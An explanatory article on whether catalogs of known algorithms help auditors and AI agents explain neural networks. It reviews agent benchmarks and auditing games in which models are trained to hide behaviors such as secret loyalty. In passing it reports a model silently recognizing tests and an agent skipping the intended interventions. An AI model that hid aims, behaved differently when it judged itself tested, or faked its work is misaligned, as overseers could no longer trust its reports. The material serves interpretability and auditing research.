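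An account may also fit well only because the researcher tested it on certain inputs. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of each attention head with its output on another tree for which backward chaining predicts the same result. On paths of up to five steps, the network performed almost as well as before. On longer paths, the same replacements in the last two layers made it confidently wrong. Tests on short paths alone would have missed this failure. Similarly, the helix did better than the nine theory-free directions for addition and subtraction, but worse for whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

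A claim that a network uses a bag of heuristics needs its own tests, because almost any set of neurons can look like one. Nikankin and colleagues defined their heuristic types by hand after looking at neurons, and they acknowledge that human preconceptions may have influenced the choice. They assigned a neuron to a type if the overlap between the problems that activated it and those the type predicts exceeded 0.6. The 91 percent figure is therefore less convincing than their removal experiments. In one, they chose which neurons to remove using only the numbers in a problem and its correct answer. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply.

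Researchers can reduce the risk further by writing down the heuristics before they look inside the model. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) does this for comparisons between quantities with units. It derives the heuristics and the correct rule from the task and treats them as competing explanations of the model's behavior, so the heuristics become catalog entries like any others. The study does not rule out exact computation, and it notes that a model may use exact computation alongside the heuristics.

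## Deciding whether a catalog is worth using in an audit

An auditor has limited time, so a catalog is worth using only if it helps the auditor reach correct accounts sooner, or reach more of them, without adding many false matches. An experiment could measure this directly by giving only some auditors a catalog and having all of them explain the same networks. Two 2026 studies of AI agents come close to this experiment, and they show which parts of the work need help, but they vary the agent's model, tools or workflow rather than the catalog.

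### AI agents that explain circuits

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called HYVE on 84 small transformers from InterpBench, whose underlying programs are known. The agent started with the circuit's location and some inputs and outputs, and had to work out what each of the 163 components did and what task the network performed. For each component, it had up to three attempts to make observations, propose a hypothesis and test it with an intervention.

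At the end, the agent gave each component one of five labels. In a network that computes the running share of the letter x, for example, the MLP that detects an x is an "indicator" and the head that averages is an "aggregator". These labels amount to a small catalog. Khan and colleagues withheld the labels until the agent had settled on its hypotheses, because they expected the labels to constrain its reasoning. They did not test this by giving the agent the labels from the start.

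| Model behind the agent | Components with the right label | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Tasks identified | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Label accuracy makes the agents look better than they are. Of the 163 components, 72 are "mappers", so an agent that always chose this label would be right 44 percent of the time. Qwen chose the right label for two thirds of the components but identified only a quarter of the tasks. Matching a component to a catalog entry can likewise give a false impression of understanding.

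The agents had more trouble testing hypotheses than proposing them. Human raters examined 17 components and found that the three stronger models' hypotheses almost always followed from their observations, with an average score of 1.94 out of 2. Their plans for testing the hypotheses scored only 1.24 to 1.71. GPT-5.4 had the best plans, but nearly half of its code failed to run. A list of algorithm names would therefore help with a step that these agents already do well. Entries that include a signature and working code for the interventions should help more. This may not hold for harder networks, because hypotheses are easy to think of for tasks such as counting and sorting. It may also not hold for newer models, which probably make fewer coding errors.

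Observing the network before guessing helped. Without the observation stage, the share of tasks Claude identified fell from 75 to 57 percent, and without the testing stage it fell to 65 percent. Gemini's share fell from 83 percent to 73 percent without observation and 69 percent without testing. The other two models lost at most four points when either stage was removed.

A trial of catalogs that scored only final answers would not show how an agent reached them. Khan and colleagues compared HYVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks, using the same Claude model for both. Both identified 77 percent of the tasks, but Claude Code ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

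Results on small networks may also be a poor guide to larger ones. Llama-3-8B uses a circuit of ten components to add three numbers. Claude described eight components correctly, and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the small networks, got one right and seven wrong. It often treated a component as a cause because the component's output resembled the answer, even where interventions showed little effect.

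### What an auditor already knows

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) compared explanations from an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 with published explanations of six circuits in language models. The agent designed its own experiments and used its tools about 14 times per component. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and had to explain them in one pass, agreed with the experts about as often as the agent did.

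Agreement with experts was a poor measure because Claude could match published explanations without relying on experiments. It had memorized the circuit that picks the right name at the end of a sentence, including the layer and number of each attention head. For another circuit, it guessed an algorithm similar to the published one without running any experiments. Haklay and colleagues point out that researchers have documented only a few such behaviors, so there are few plausible answers. Claude's explanations of the name circuit did depend partly on the evidence, since they became much worse when noise made up more than 70 percent of the experimental results.

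Current models learn a catalog of algorithms in training, as human researchers do in their education, so it is hard to form a group of auditors without one.

Experts can also make false matches. One head in Pythia-160M had been published as a "previous-token head", a standard type. When Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 ordinary texts, it gave the previous token the most attention in only 42 percent of cases.

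One proposed check does not rely on expert labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. Groups of heads were scored from −1 to 1 on how well they cluster by this measure. Random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. Auditors could apply the same check to heads they assign to one catalog entry. A low score would not prove the entry wrong, because two heads can do the same job on differently encoded information.

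### A trial that would measure the benefit

A useful trial would need networks whose algorithms the organizers know but have not published. Each network would go to three groups of auditors:

- one without a catalog
- one with a catalog that contains the right entry
- one with the same catalog after the organizers have removed that entry.

The second group would show how much a catalog helps when it includes the network's algorithm, and the third would show how much a catalog misleads when it doesn't. All auditors would record their time and number of tests, and they could answer that nothing fits. The organizers would score each account by how well it predicts the network's responses to new inputs and interventions, so an auditor could be right without naming the algorithm.

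The value of the catalog also depends on how often it covers the networks that people actually audit. Let c be the share it covers, G the gain in correct accounts when the right entry is present, and H the loss when it is missing. The catalog improves the overall result if

cG > (1 − c)H, which means c > H / (G + H).

Suppose auditors without a catalog are right 50 percent of the time. If a catalog raises this to 70 percent when it contains the right entry and lowers it to 40 percent when it doesn't, it is worth using only if it covers more than a third of the networks. The Clock and Pizza algorithms could account for only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained on modular addition, so a catalog with just those two entries would barely be worth using even for this well-studied task.

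The trial should count false matches separately, because a confident wrong account can do more harm in an audit than no account. Detecting an increase from 20 to 40 percent would take about 80 independent audits per group, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect. That many audits would be difficult for human experts but feasible with AI agents. An extra group could receive only the algorithms' names, which would show whether the signatures and tests are the useful part.

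### The precedent in software

Software engineers have used similar catalogs for decades. A disassembler, which turns a compiled program back into readable instructions, can identify standard functions by comparing their bytes with a library of signatures. The signatures leave blanks for addresses that differ between programs. In the 1980s, researchers built libraries of standard program plans, such as ways to search a list or add up its items, and tried to find these plans in source code.

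Byte signatures work well when a compiler has copied the same function into many programs almost unchanged, but they can fail when another compiler produces different bytes. Training doesn't copy anything, so two networks with the same algorithm may have no weights in common. The program plans are a better comparison because they must match many ways of writing the same procedure. But people wrote the source code, often using methods they had learned from each other, whereas a network may use a method that nobody has taught. An analyst can also read the instructions in an unmatched function, while the unmatched part of a network is just a block of numbers.

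The closest equivalent to a signature may be a set of example networks for each catalog entry. An auditor could compare these with an unknown network using the method in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, whose tests included toy networks and pretrained language models.

### When an entry explains only part of a tiny network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform exactly specified tasks. ARC's *AlgZoo* discusses three that read a list one number at a time and then give the position of the second-largest:

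| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | in part |

Part of the largest network is easy to recognize. Two of its 16 neurons, here called p and q, approximately follow the rule

p ← ReLU(p + q), q ← ReLU(x − p − q),

where x is the next number and the right sides use the old values. Starting from zero, the list 3, 8, 5 gives (0, 3), then (3, 5), then (8, 0). The sum p + q is 3, 8 and 8, the largest number so far. Other neurons hold the maximum of all the numbers except one. For this list, leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 8, 5 and 8, and the smallest of these is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99 percent accurate, but it needs 22 neurons. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network are densely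 connected, and ARC could not match them to the handmade version.

An auditor using a catalog with an entry for running maxima would have found the first two neurons quickly. The catalog would not have explained why the network is right 95.3 percent of the time, which ARC's standard requires. Under that standard, an explanation must let someone estimate the accuracy from the weights at least as precisely as they could by testing random inputs with the same amount of computation.

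ARC also judges whether an explanation is complete by counting the bits of coincidence it leaves unexplained. For the ten-parameter network, the explanation leaves 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 bits for comparisons, and 22 bits for two pairs of numbers that happen to be almost equal, which total 40 bits. Training plausibly applied at least that much selection, so ARC considers this network fully understood.

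ARC would consider even an estimate as good as random testing a major breakthrough for the 432-parameter network. Its follow-up contest, run with AIcrowd, starts with networks that have random weights because trained ones are "remarkably hard", according to the contest page. This difficulty is discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a language model completely, with or without a catalog. A partial explanation can often be enough for an audit, which may only need to explain one kind of error.

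### Hidden aims and other questions without a textbook answer

Textbook algorithms solve precisely defined problems, such as sorting a list. Auditors often ask whether a model deceives its users, why it refuses a request, or whether it has a hidden aim, and algorithms textbooks don't cover these questions.

Researchers test tools for such audits with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden behavior and see whether an investigator can find it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains that researchers usually measure a tool by how much better an investigator does with it than without it. A trial of catalogs needs the same comparison. The paper also warns that results can depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behavior, and that success may not carry over to behaviors that arise naturally.

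*AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with planted behaviors of 14 kinds, including excessive deference to users and secret loyalty to a country. The models don't disclose these behaviors when asked. An AI investigator did best with tools that study a model without examining its internals, especially tools that use other models to generate varied prompts. Some tools that performed well by themselves did not help the investigator. A catalog with correct entries could likewise fail to help an auditor who cannot turn them into good tests.

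Tools that look inside a model can still help without a list of algorithms. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Investigators with this tool outperformed baselines at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognized a test without mentioning it. Because training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings with other methods.

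A catalog could include smaller operations that might contribute to a hidden aim, such as detecting a certain name or suppressing an answer. But finding one would show little about the aim, because harmless behavior uses them too. For now, a catalog is most useful when the audit depends on a precise computation, such as when an agent has miscalculated a total or lost track of which file it changed.

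### What laboratories now prioritize

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both moved away from complete reverse engineering. Lindsey gives another reason for Anthropic's shift, which is that models' written reasoning may reveal less of what they do as they improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly. Some monitors in production are already based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defense.

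Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind now choose safety problems that their team is well placed to solve and measure progress on them empirically. An auditor could similarly judge a catalog by whether it helps with a particular problem rather than by how much of the network it labels.

Some researchers doubt that complete explanations are a distant goal. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret, but that ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share that were to 99 or 100 percent. Cammarata also expects agents to run large-scale experiments on neurons and circuits. If that works, researchers may soon find many mechanisms that no textbook contains, and a catalog built from them would cover much more than today's.

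The laboratories' priorities reflect a judgment about which research will produce useful results soon, and are not evidence that catalogs fail. But an auditor who has to explain an incident within days has little reason to start with a long list of algorithms. The auditor would do better to locate the relevant computation first, then consult the catalog if that computation has a precise definition.

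### An example of an audit record

Even a short catalog search involves choices that a reader cannot reconstruct from the final claim, so the record should list the candidates, the predictions and the failures. The following example and all its results are invented.

The network is a six-layer transformer with 5 million parameters. Each input contains 20 items, each with an arrow to a randomly chosen item, and specifies one item as the start. The network must output the item reached by following eight arrows from the start, and it does so correctly on 96 percent of 10,000 new inputs.

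The auditor lists four candidate algorithms before looking inside the network. One is pointer doubling, in which the network finds the destinations one, two, four and eight arrows away in its first four layers. To test for it, the auditor runs the network on two inputs with different arrows. After layer 4, the auditor copies the activations at the starting item from the second run into the first. If the network uses exact doubling, it would have finished by then, so the first run should now give the second input's answer.

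It rarely does. The attention patterns suggest that the distances are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 instead, so the auditor adds this as a fifth candidate. If it is right, the copied activations point to an item five arrows along in the second input. The network should then follow the first input's arrows for three more steps and usually end at an item that is wrong for both inputs. The auditor sets a pass mark of 85 percent and tests this prediction on 1,000 new pairs of inputs, chosen so that the candidates predict different answers.

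| Candidate | Prediction | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all answers | Needs rows for 20²⁰ sets of arrows | 5 million parameters | Rejected |
| One arrow per layer | Cannot get beyond six arrows | 96% right at eight | Rejected |
| Name the item with the most incoming arrows | About 5% right if every item has exactly one | 93% right | Rejected as the main method |
| Exact doubling | Copying gives the second input's answer | 4% of pairs | Rejected |
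| Uneven steps (added later) | Copying gives the item three arrows further on | 91% of new pairs | Kept |

In the controls, the last test succeeds on 5 percent of pairs in an untrained copy of the network and on 6 percent with a deliberately wrong candidate, which predicts four more steps instead of three. Of four other training runs, three also show uneven steps and one shows exact doubling.

**Share of behavior explained.** When the auditor replaces everything outside the proposed circuit with average activations, the network still gets 88 percent of inputs right. When the auditor removes the circuit instead, the network gets 17 percent right. Always naming the item with the most incoming arrows would score about the same, so the network may fall back on that rule. The proposed procedure never makes a mistake, so it explains none of the network's 400 errors.

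**Time.** The audit took 11 hours, three of them spent on rejected candidates.

The claim reads, "On random lists of 20 items, this network finds the eighth item mainly by combining short pointers into longer ones. Interventions support the step from five arrows to eight, but only attention patterns support the earlier steps. We cannot explain the network's errors, and we have not tested lists of other lengths."
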